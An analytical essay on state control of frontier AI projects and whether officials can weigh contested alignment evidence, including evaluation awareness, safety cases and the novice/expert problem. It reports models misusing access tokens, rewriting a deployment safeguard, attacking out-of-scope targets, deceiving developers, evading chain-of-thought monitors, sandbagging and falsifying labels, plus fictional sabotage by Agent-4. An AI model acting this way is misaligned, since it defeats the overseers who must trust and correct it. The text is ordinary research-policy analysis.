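# Government control of advanced AI projects, and whether officials can judge alignment problems

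## State control of AI projects, and what judging alignment involves

Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies' managers decide what to train and when to use and release it. Some of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. That prospect has prompted proposals for government direction, in which officials would make the main decisions in an AI project, whoever owns it.

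Whether it would be wise for governments to direct AI projects depends partly on the technical problem of alignment. A model is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, including when nobody is observing it or when it is more capable than they are. Developers cannot yet be sure that a model is aligned. The evidence is incomplete and hard to interpret, and an official in charge of a project would have to act on it or find someone trustworthy who could interpret it.

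### Degrees of state control

The lightest form of state control is voluntary testing. A company gives a government body access to an unreleased model, and the body tests it and reports its findings, which the company can ignore. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The United States also has a testing center.

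Under mandatory approval, a company needs the state's consent before proceeding. China has had a version of this since August 2023. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can veto the finished product, but the company still chooses what to build.

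The state can go further and compel a company through a contract or a legal order. A government that buys AI services can insist on terms of use and threaten to take its business elsewhere, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly over such terms. Public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stopped on June 12, 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

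The broadest American tool of this kind is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, which the Act defines broadly. The Act also authorizes loans, purchases and purchase commitments to expand production, and lets the government collect information from industry. In April 2020, the US health department used the Act to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors. In October 2023, President Biden used its information-gathering powers to require AI developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025. Lawyers dispute whether the government can use its power over orders to make a company build something it does not already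 sell, such as a model without its usual safeguards.

A shareholding makes the state a part owner of a company. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. How much control a stake gives depends on its terms, and the US government got no seat on Intel's board.

Soft nationalization is government control through contracts, emergency powers, security rules or shareholdings, without full ownership. It differs from any single measure above because the controls accumulate. A government worried about national security might monitor a company's daily operations, then restrict its customers, then vet its researchers, classify some of their work, direct part of its computing power and put someone on its board. Large American weapons makers are already in roughly this position. Private shareholders own them, but the state is their main customer, grants staff their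 security clearances and decides which foreign buyers they may serve. Some of the pressure can be informal. Officials can ask to follow a company's progress, and a manager who knows what powers they hold in reserve will probably agree.

The argument for expecting soft nationalization instead of an outright takeover is mostly about scale. Frontier AI has absorbed more than a trillion dollars of private money, and several of the corporations behind it are worth over a trillion dollars each. Their AI work is so entangled with the rest of their business that seizing it would bring years of litigation and a shock to the stock market. A government also usually wants particular things, such as cyber defense, military uses, and keeping the technology from China, and it can get those without owning the companies. Critics answer that these obstacles apply to an ordinary technology in ordinary times.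 If officials came to believe that AI far beyond human ability was close and dangerous, they would find a way around the legal and financial trouble, and the result might look just like full nationalization. The disagreement is therefore largely about how alarmed officials will become, and how soon. Advocates of the soft nationalization view expect officials to become concerned some years later than AI researchers, and to take partial measures in the meantime. That is plausible for the early years, but it doesn't settle how far government control would eventually go.

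The strongest form of state control is a central project, in which a single national AGI effort under government command absorbs or replaces the competing companies. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, in which the US Army directed the building of the first atomic bombs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the United States would eventually have a similar project for AI.

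### Ownership, command and oversight

These arrangements involve three different powers, so more ownership does not necessarily mean more control. Owners hold the assets and take the profits. Whoever has command makes the main decisions. Overseers can inspect the project and object, and may or may not be able to stop anything.

Governments often have some of these powers without the others. When President Wilson took control of the American railroads in December 1917, the government had command without ownership. A federal administration ran the trains, while the companies kept their shares and received compensation. Intel is closer to the reverse, ownership without command. In 2025, the US government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters, although it owns almost none of the company. At Los Alamos, the government owned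 the laboratory and the University of California operated it under contract. When UK AISI tests a model, it has some oversight but neither of the other powers.

The distinction matters for safety because an evaluator may understand a model's failures well but have no power to halt its release, while a minister with that power may not understand the evaluator's findings. Buying shares in the developer would not give the evaluator that power or help the minister understand the findings.

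### Alignment, and the decisions that depend on it

Developers train a model by adjusting a vast set of numbers (the model weights) until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. They then study the result to find out what they have made. A model that scored well in training may have learned the intended aim, or something that only matched it in the situations its trainers thought of.

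In current systems the gap often looks like too much eagerness to complete a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a case in which a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a secret access token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service, though nothing in the conversation explicitly permitted this. In another case, a safeguard allowed software to be deployed only from the main, reviewed branch of the code. Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception and then tried to deploy.

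Someone at the top of a project has to judge alignment at several points. At the start of a training run, there is no model to test yet, so they have to rely on the record of earlier models and the plans for catching problems. They have to judge it again during the run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes counting signs of misbehavior as training proceeds and using them to decide whether to continue or modify a run.

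The next stage is internal use, which outsiders easily overlook. A company's engineers are usually the first to work with a new model, often giving it access to valuable code and computers, so a badly aligned model can do damage before the public hears of it. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that the model had to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment. It also paused workloads that did not comply with the new safeguards.

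Releasing a model exposes it to millions of people and whatever situations they think of. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published, since others may have copied them.

Pausing is perhaps the hardest decision, because the drawbacks are immediate and the evidence is seldom conclusive. Race dynamics, the pressure to cut safety work because a rival may finish first, also make pausing harder. Whoever orders a pause needs some idea of what finding would justify ending it.

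The more control the state has, the more of these decisions reach an official. A regulator with a veto over products faces only the release decision. The head of a central project would face all the decisions, starting with the training run, about which the least is known.

### The evidence that reaches decision-makers

Most of the evidence comes from behavioral tests, or evaluations, in which a tester puts a model in a prepared situation and records what it does. One of OpenAI's tests used the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, a collection of hacking challenges. Testers planted a second copy of the prize in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on this bait in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

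UK AISI also gave Astra a different test, with simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went after targets outside its assignment. Its methods included inventing identities to deceive the developers of an open-source project, and building trust with legitimate contributions before submitting malicious code. When the instructions expressly ruled out the internet, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. These results are consistent with the perfect score on the bait test, because the designers of the two tests had thought of different temptations. A leader who had seen only the bait test could have thought the problem was solved, while one who had seen only the hacking test would have formed a quite different opinion of the model.

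A test can also measure the wrong thing. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan relays Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would not help a person in crisis.

A second source of evidence is inspection of a model's internals. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is representing from its internal numerical activity. Developers also monitor the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, which is strictly an output but serves much the same purpose. Both methods can expose a bad motive behind a harmless-looking action, but they don't give a complete record of what went on in the model. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. When testers instructed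 Astra to underperform on purpose, the monitors meant to catch this could fail to detect it. These were mostly artificial trials in which the model was told to evade, but they show that a chain of thought with nothing incriminating in it is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Training records show what data a model learned from, which behavior was rewarded and when worrying behavior first appeared. An investigator can use them to check whether the developers accidentally rewarded deception, but they don't necessarily show what the model learned from those rewards. Astra's ability to control its own chain of thought grew during training, although OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded such control. OpenAI was still looking for the cause at publication.

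Incident reports are the most concrete evidence, but they come late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a UK AISI hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's general-release safeguards were off, so 9 in 43 is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic still cited the uncertainty created by recent incidents when it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Incident reports also cover only the problems that somebody noticed.

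### Evaluation awareness

A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model recognized that it was being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, makes every kind of behavioral evidence less reliable, and it has increased as models have become more capable.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, measured how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated. Its staff had three days to test a near-final version for deception and sabotage in six artificial environments, and they could read the chain of thought for two of those days. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo rarely found the misbehavior it was looking for. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.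 Apollo concluded, in comments OpenAI published in the card, that with so much awareness and so little time, the low rates gave no substantial evidence about the model's alignment, good or bad. A busy official who saw only the rates would probably read them as excellent news.

thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic looked for signs of awareness in Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as in its output. Investigators with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts reached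 that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behavior.

A natural fear is that models behave better when they are being tested, and some evidence supports it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. The experiment added one line to a task that invited cheating, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7% with the added line, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

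OpenAI's researchers found the opposite pattern. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), although the test cases were only approximately matched to real ones. The results depended on what the model guessed the test was for. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it took the exercise for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was under evaluation, this made no significant difference, but naming the right or the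 wrong objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

An earlier study, *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025), also reports effects in both directions. It describes models that try to pass the test, and models that comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. A decision-maker therefore cannot subtract a fixed amount from a good score, because the score may be too high or too low, depending on what the model took the exercise to be.

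UK AISI found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but the institute could not determine how much this influenced its attacks. The results would be much less alarming if Astra attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted on real systems. A model that expects tests everywhere may therefore be dangerous, because it could mistake real systems for simulated ones.

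Some findings are less worrying. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behavior had so far been modest. OpenAI tried to reduce the chance of models recognizing a test by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company. Astra mentioned being evaluated in only 9.6% of them, and it drew 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did better when analysts excluded every case in which either model had voiced suspicion. This is better evidence than a staged test can give, though it would miss cases where a model suspected a test without saying so.

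### Safety cases, and why specialists disagree

Because no single kind of evidence is enough, developers and evaluators increasingly combine several kinds into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They are useful because they require the developer to state each claim separately, so a critic can challenge one without disputing everything.

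In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that under a November 2026 agreement, six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining four such claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The tests support the second claim only to the extent that the model cannot distinguish them from real use. The fourth depends on a chain of thought that has become harder to monitor. If monitors cannot detect that reasoning, the third claim is also in doubt, because the company could have missed attempts.

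Anthropic also numbers its claims and states which ones have become weaker with each new model. For Mythos 5.2, it judged that stronger covert abilities weakened some of the claims but did not overturn its conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi accepts that judgment for now but sees a risk that a company using this method could accept a series of small changes and keep relying on an argument that is no longer credible.

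thezvi also flatly rejects Anthropic's conclusion that internal use of that model had not doubled the pace of the company's AI research, a threshold that triggers further obligations. thezvi cites an estimated speedup of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that nobody could rule out a doubling on those numbers. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Both sides understood the technical issues but disagreed about how much doubt should be enough to treat a threshold as crossed, and a leader would have to settle that question even with perfect briefings.

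Specialists disagree more about the larger question of how hard alignment is, and more data of the present kind may not settle it. All the evidence comes from systems that people can still check to some extent. Nobody can safely test the most important case in advance, which is a system more capable than its overseers and with real power to act. Optimists point out that failures have tended to appear early and in minor forms, that developers then train against them, and that the next model usually does better, as Astra did. Pessimists reply that training against visible failures removes only the visible ones. A model that had learned to recognize tests would produce the same improving scores. Since both sides expect scores to improve, better scores cannot settle the disagreement. A reliable way of reading a model's aims from its internals might settle it, as might a demonstration that good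 behavior carries over to situations the model has no reason to think are tests. Researchers have started work on both.

They also disagree about whether AI systems can do the checking as models become too capable for human reviewers to check. AI already does much of this work. Other models graded many of the tests described above and read the chains of thought. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats evaluation awareness and similar behavior as a major practical obstacle to safety testing. It also warns that as developers hand more of their oversight to AI, the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself.

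## Whether project leaders must understand alignment themselves

A leader who cannot check the evidence about a model has to rely on people who can, and those people disagree. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky (2022) concludes that this makes ignorance among leaders very dangerous. He argues that everyone with final authority over a project should be fully aware of how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and that a government starting a new project will by default appoint leaders who lack this awareness.

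Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on alignment before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He wrote the document in 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. MIRI's staff spent several years trying to write a version they were happy with, then released the draft almost unedited.

### Six conditions for an adequate project

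Yudkowsky's project needs all of the following:

- trustworthy command, meaning that the people who control the project and any AGI it runs, both legally and in practice, will not undo its safeguards
- research closure, the ability to keep discoveries inside a trusted group instead of publishing by default
- operational security strong enough to keep foreign intelligence services from taking the code
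- a credible commitment, among leaders and staff, to the common good
- an alignment mindset, meaning that someone with technical control can devise new and deep safety measures, and that everyone expects the work to be hard and dangerous
- enough computing power, staff and unpublished insight to stay a year or more ahead of less careful rivals

The conditions depend on each other. A project needs its lead to have time for safety work, and it needs secrecy to keep the lead. A summary of MIRI's strategy from 2017 listed nearly the same conditions and added that no existing project met them all.

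Trustworthy command and alignment mindset are the conditions that concern a leader's understanding. Yudkowsky describes several levels of each, but he cares most about the line between adequate and inadequate. Command is at the token level if the people in power merely don't oppose the idea of aligning AGI. It is adequate when the entire command structure, including every member of the board that has the final say, understands the difficulty and the danger. Such a board would not object if the technical leaders were ready to erase the disks should the board suddenly decide to publish the AI.

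A project makes a token effort at alignment mindset if some of its commanders vaguely understand that an AI won't automatically do what the boss wants, and have hired people to work on the problem. A project with an adequate alignment mindset treats building AGI as mostly a matter of aligning it. Its technical lead has already shown the ability to come up with deep safety measures, and has practically unlimited political capital to get them adopted. The staff have written down the assumptions that safety depends on, and they keep checking whether those assumptions are true.

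He expects different levels of understanding from different people. The technical lead must be able to do alignment research, while the board only has to know how badly alignment can go wrong. A minister in the board's place would need to know enough not to overrule someone who can read a model's internals, but would not need to read them personally.

Yudkowsky also remarks that when two projects merge, the result has the lower of their two standards. For example, a lab that keeps its secrets would start to leak after merging with one that doesn't. A central project that absorbed several companies would have the lowest standard among them on every condition.

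### The steps of the argument

The argument behind these standards goes roughly like this. Alignment is extremely hard, and nobody can repair a failure in a sufficiently capable system afterwards. Some dangers give little warning, so the project needs someone who can anticipate them before the evidence is clear. That person's precautions will slow the project and make its systems less capable, and the project will adopt them only if the person has real power. But whoever holds final command can take that power away, and commanders who don't see the point of the precautions are likely to do so when a rival is close behind. Commanders who don't understand alignment also can't solve the problem by hiring someone who does, because they can't tell who that is. A newly persuaded government will therefore probably choose the wrong people.

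Specialists dispute the premise about difficulty more than any other. Yudkowsky restated it in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that he considers it too hard to get any significant chance of human survivors by any strategy. He thinks the task is possible in principle, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that really work.

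How much a leader's understanding of alignment matters depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, the project will probably be safe even if its leader does not understand alignment. If nobody alive can do it, good advice is useful only for persuading the leader to stop. The leader's understanding matters most between these extremes, where a good team could make the system safe if it had time and authority, but a badly chosen team could not.

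The premise about warnings looks weaker than it did in 2017. Models have since misbehaved in many minor, visible ways, such as when GPT-6 Astra used an access token that nobody had offered it. A leader can learn from such incidents without being able to do research, but the lessons help only if serious failures resemble the minor ones.

The premise about overruling needs little defense, because someone always has final authority. Even a technical lead with unlimited political capital can make the final decisions only for as long as that person allows it.

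### Graham's design paradox

The claim that leaders can't hire for work they don't understand comes from *Great Hackers* (Graham, 2004), in which the programmer and investor Paul Graham discusses how to manage programmers. He suggests that an article on the subject for managers who can't program could consist of the words "give up", because such managers can't tell which programmers are good.

Graham calls a similar problem the design paradox. If a car company's executives have bad taste, they can't get beautiful cars just by deciding to hire a great designer, because portfolios won't help them recognize one. Prizes and past jobs won't help much either, since in his opinion these depend more on fashion and connections than on ability. He thinks this is why American cars are ugly.

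Yudkowsky applied the paradox to alignment, arguing that a leader with ordinary caution can't recognize someone with a deeper kind, and that a leader with no worries can't tell useful paranoia from empty talk about safety. Neither is likely to notice that anything is missing. He saw no instructions such a leader could follow to improve, and he thought this made alignment mindset the hardest of his conditions to meet.

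The paradox is persuasive about beauty because an executive without taste has no independent test for it. But outsiders can test many other skills by their results. Passengers who could never design an aircraft can see whether it lands, and General Leslie Groves, who was not a physicist, chose Robert Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos. How far the paradox applies to alignment depends on whether outsiders can see alignment work succeed or fail, which at present they can in some cases.

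Graham also says that skilled programmers can't recognize each other on sight either. When he first met Trevor Blackwell, whom he now considers a great hacker, he took him for an idiot and tried to have him shown out of the office. In Graham's experience, the only way to judge a programmer is to work with him on something. If the same is true of alignment researchers, the person who appoints them will need more than technical skill. A leader would have to work with them for a while, which a busy official might find harder to arrange than a course of briefings.

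The paradox is also a problem for anyone who invokes it. Yudkowsky wrote that, as of 2017, getting an adequate mindset essentially required trusting him or Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI. An official who accepted the whole argument could not check that claim. In the comments under the published version, MIRI's Rob Bensinger wrote that both men felt their past alignment research had failed. He also wrote that one of MIRI's greatest shortages was of competent executives who understood its aims and could run large projects mostly by themselves. If an organization devoted to the problem had trouble finding such people, a government department probably would too.

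### Delegation, with a worked example

The usual reply is that leaders can delegate. Heads of government ask someone competent how large a risk is and then decide whether to accept it. They don't inspect bridges or read drug trials themselves. An example with invented figures shows when this works and when it fails.

Suppose that 20% of models like the one under discussion are misaligned, and that a test catches 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the test clears 80 of the 200 misaligned ones and 720 of the 800 sound ones. A model that the test clears therefore has an 80 in 800, or 10%, chance of being misaligned.

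An official who believes the test catches 95% of misaligned models gets a different answer. If that were true, only 10 misaligned models would pass, along with the same 720 sound ones, so the risk would be 10 in 730, or about 1.4%. If the project must stop whenever the risk is above 5%, the official would continue, while a specialist who knows the test would stop. They agree on the rule, the test result and the arithmetic, and disagree only about how good the test is.

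In general, if *p* is the risk beforehand, *c* the share of misaligned models that the test catches and *f* the share of sound models that it wrongly flags, the risk after a clean result is *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]. With *p* at 20% and *f* at 10%, different values of *c* give these results:

| Misaligned models caught | Risk after a clean result | Decision at a 5% limit |
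|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | stop |
| 60% | 10% | stop |
| 81% | 5% | borderline |
| 95% | 1.4% | continue |

The official doesn't need the exact catch rate, only whether it is above or below about 81%. Overrating the test sometimes has no effect on the decision. With a limit of 15% both people would continue, and with a limit of 1% both would stop. At the 5% limit, the mistake matters only if the test doesn't flag the model. If it does, the risk is 60% on the true figure and 70% on the official's, and either is reason enough to stop.

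The top row of the table is perhaps closest to current practice. If a test flags misaligned models no more often than it flags sound ones, the risk stays at 20%. Apollo Research judged its own tests of Astra to be about this uninformative.

An honest adviser who knows how good the test is can close this gap, even if the official knows nothing about interpretability or training. If the adviser reports a catch rate of 60%, the official calculates a risk of 10% and stops. The official still decides whether to accept a 5% risk. That decision properly belongs to officials because it depends on what the public stands to gain and lose, and knowing about neural networks gives the adviser no special authority over that.

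The gap returns when a second adviser disagrees with the first. Suppose one says that the test catches 60% and the other says 95%. An official who thinks they are equally likely to be right should put the risk at 5.9% and stop. An official who thinks the optimist has a two-in-three chance of being right should put it at 4.4% and continue. The decision changes when confidence in the pessimist falls below about 40%, so it depends on how much the official trusts each adviser on a subject the official doesn't understand.

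The advisers might also agree about the test but disagree about how common misalignment is. If one starts with an estimate of 5% and the other with 50%, the same clean result lowers their estimates to 2.3% and 31%. Those are still far apart, though better testing would eventually bring them closer.

### Choosing between experts

Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can be justified in trusting one expert over another while remaining a novice. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Each gives some help to an official choosing between advisers on alignment, but all five are hard to apply to that subject.

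A briefing consists mostly of arguments, and an official can seldom accept their conclusions by checking the steps that lead to them. Most of the premises that matter are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only experts can assess them. He calls a statement exoteric if novices can assess it too. An official can confirm that Astra sometimes went after targets outside its assignment, but whether a more capable successor would do the same is esoteric.

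Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from watching the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other can't answer, the best explanation may be that the first knows more. He adds that speed and polish are poor signs of greater knowledge, since a well-coached witness has both. When Graham visited MIT's AI laboratory as a student, he was intimidated by how fast everyone talked, but he then discovered that he could talk that fast too without thinking any faster.

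Even when one adviser really is better at debating alignment, that advantage can mislead an official. A pessimist can dismiss any clean result by saying that the model recognized the test, and an optimist can dismiss any alarming result as a false positive. Both replies are sometimes correct, but advisers can make them whatever the truth is, so always having an answer is weak evidence of being right. An official would do better to ask each adviser, before the test, what result would change their mind.

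The agreement of other experts seems a safer guide, and Goldman shows when it is worthless. Suppose an expert X believes some hypothesis H, and a second expert, Y, agrees. X's belief counts as evidence to the extent that X would be more likely to believe H if it were true than if it were false. Y's agreement multiplies the weight of that evidence by a further ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

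If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of any number of followers, even if each follows X only 40% of the time, as long as they are equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong.

The same reasoning applies to tests. In the worked example, a second clean result from an independent test of the same quality would cut the risk from 10% to 4.7%, and the project could go ahead. But if the second test only repeats the first, because the model recognizes both by the same signs, the risk stays at 10%. Alignment researchers often read each other's papers, use the same methods and draw conclusions from the same few system cards. An official who counts how many of them agree may therefore be counting the same evidence many times.

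Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. This objection has some merit, because when people choose carefully whom to follow, their choice gives a novice some evidence even if they have no separate knowledge of the subject. The official then has to judge how carefully they chose, which is easier than judging the alignment question but still takes effort.

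Counting experts helps least when they disagree, and on alignment even people with similar fears disagree. Yudkowsky's document argued that the first AGI should have a narrow task because this would be easier to align than a system meant to work out what humanity really wants. In the comments, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted this and thought the second kind of system might well be easier to align. Yudkowsky answered that it was much harder. Both take the danger seriously, so an official who already accepted that AGI is dangerous would still need to decide which of them was right about what to build.

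Credentials have a related weakness. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and doctrines the examiners accept. Credentials are valuable in a field whose methods have proved themselves, but alignment has no licensing body, and a distinguished career in machine learning mainly shows that someone can make models more capable. Yudkowsky would advise an outsider determined to start a project to talk to a brilliant computer security researcher before a brilliant machine learning researcher, because security work trains people to look for the assumption that fails. An official could take that advice without understanding either field, but would have to trust Yudkowsky's account of the problem.

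An outsider can more easily discover an expert's interests. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Most of the people who know a frontier model well work for the company that wants to sell it, and many own shares in that company. Independent evaluators often need the company's permission to test the model. Some critics of the companies also have interests, because they depend on donors who are worried about AI. An official can learn all this in an afternoon but still won't know how much to discount each expert's claims. Goldman also warns that a novice will find it much harder to detect a bias shared by a whole field than a fee paid to one expert.

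He puts most hope in track records. A statement that only experts can judge now may be one that anyone can check later. Only an astronomer can say today that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it was true. An expert who repeatedly gets such things right must know something, especially if the question had countless possible answers, such as how to land a spacecraft on the moon. Once novices have verified a few experts in this way, they can reasonably give some credit to the people those experts trained and the colleagues they recommend.

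Alignment offers more opportunities to check experts' judgment against results than people usually assume. Rival advisers can write down what they expect from the next model before anyone tests it. Researchers also build "model organisms", which are models deliberately given bad aims, to test detection methods. An official who understands none of these methods can still count how many planted flaws each team finds. That count would give a rough estimate of the catch rate in the worked example, which is the number the official most needs.

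But the records are short, and a team that finds planted flaws may still miss flaws that arose naturally in training. Nobody has a record with systems too capable for people to check, which is the important case. Optimists and pessimists mostly make the same predictions about earlier systems, so results from those systems do little to show who is right. Even a record of failure is hard to interpret. Yudkowsky's disappointment with his own research could count against his judgment or support his claim that the problem is very hard.

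Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers*, uses the term "cognitive island" for a subject in which only an expert can evaluate another expert. Non-experts have no test for expertise in the subject, and it has no link to another subject that does have such a test. People with poor judgment can then choose poor experts, who reinforce that judgment. Nguyen thinks looking for experts in such subjects is risky but not hopeless.

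By this definition, alignment isn't entirely an island today. It has links to computer security and ordinary machine learning, where programs either run or don't, and planted flaws give outsiders a rough test. It comes closer to being an island as systems become more capable than the people who check them, which is also when the highest-stakes decisions arise.

Goldman describes his conclusion as mixed, because novices sometimes have good grounds for choosing between experts but often don't. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic. It agrees that novices have no hope of settling the technical question themselves, and also questions whether assessing the experts will reliably lead them to a better justified judgment. How well real officials do is partly an empirical question, and researchers have run experiments with non-expert judges.

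Technical literacy would help with several of these difficulties. It means understanding how a system works and fails well enough to question specialists and weigh their evidence. A technically literate official couldn't do the research, but would know to ask how specialists had measured the catch rate, whether the model had recognized the test, and whether two reassuring results came from the same method. In the example, good answers to those questions would be enough for the official to judge correctly whether the figure was above or below 81%.

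### A fictional committee

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, depicts a government making this kind of decision. It is fiction, so it can't show how real officials would behave, but it has had some influence on them. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that does most of its research. The safety team notices that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using its abilities to spoil the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than it should. The evidence is inconclusive because the probes are known for false positives. The company's leaders consider going back to an older model but hesitate because a Chinese rival is only two months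 behind. Then a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company managers.

The committee faces the two-adviser problem when it hears two briefings. The worried researchers want to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give away the American lead. The chief executive, who only pretends to be neutral, proposes a tempting compromise of some extra training and monitoring that would let work continue at almost full speed.

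*AI 2027* has two endings, which diverge at a committee vote decided 6–4. If the committee votes to continue, quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. If it votes to slow down, humans keep control. The members who vote to slow down know no more about alignment than their counterparts in the other ending. They respond to public pressure and their own fear. The company brings in several dozen outside researchers only after the vote, giving it about five times the expertise it had before. These researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them in contradictory lies.

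The story supports a different point from Yudkowsky's. Frightened novices can give experts more time, and with enough of it, experts can turn an esoteric dispute into evidence that novices can follow. This depends on the members fearing the right thing, since an equally ignorant committee that was more afraid of China would have voted the other way.

The scenario portrays the Chinese leadership less favorably. Hundreds of experts claim to have an alignment strategy that won't slow the work down, and officials who badly want one choose a plan that seems sound to everyone present. According to a note to the scenario, it has always been easy in a field this young to find at least one expert who will call almost anything safe, especially their own idea.

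Technical literacy also has limits in the story. In the ending where the race continues, Agent-4's successor builds a tool for reading models' thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test case but falsely reports that the successor's own thoughts are harmless. An official who asked how well the tool had performed would get a reassuring but useless answer, and so would a specialist.

AI 2027 does not recommend either of its endings as a plan, although it treats slowing down as the better choice. Axios reported in July 2026 that a newer proposal from the same team would delay superintelligence until 2040 and require more transparency from AI companies. Such a delay would give officials longer track records to go by.

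### Officials and executives

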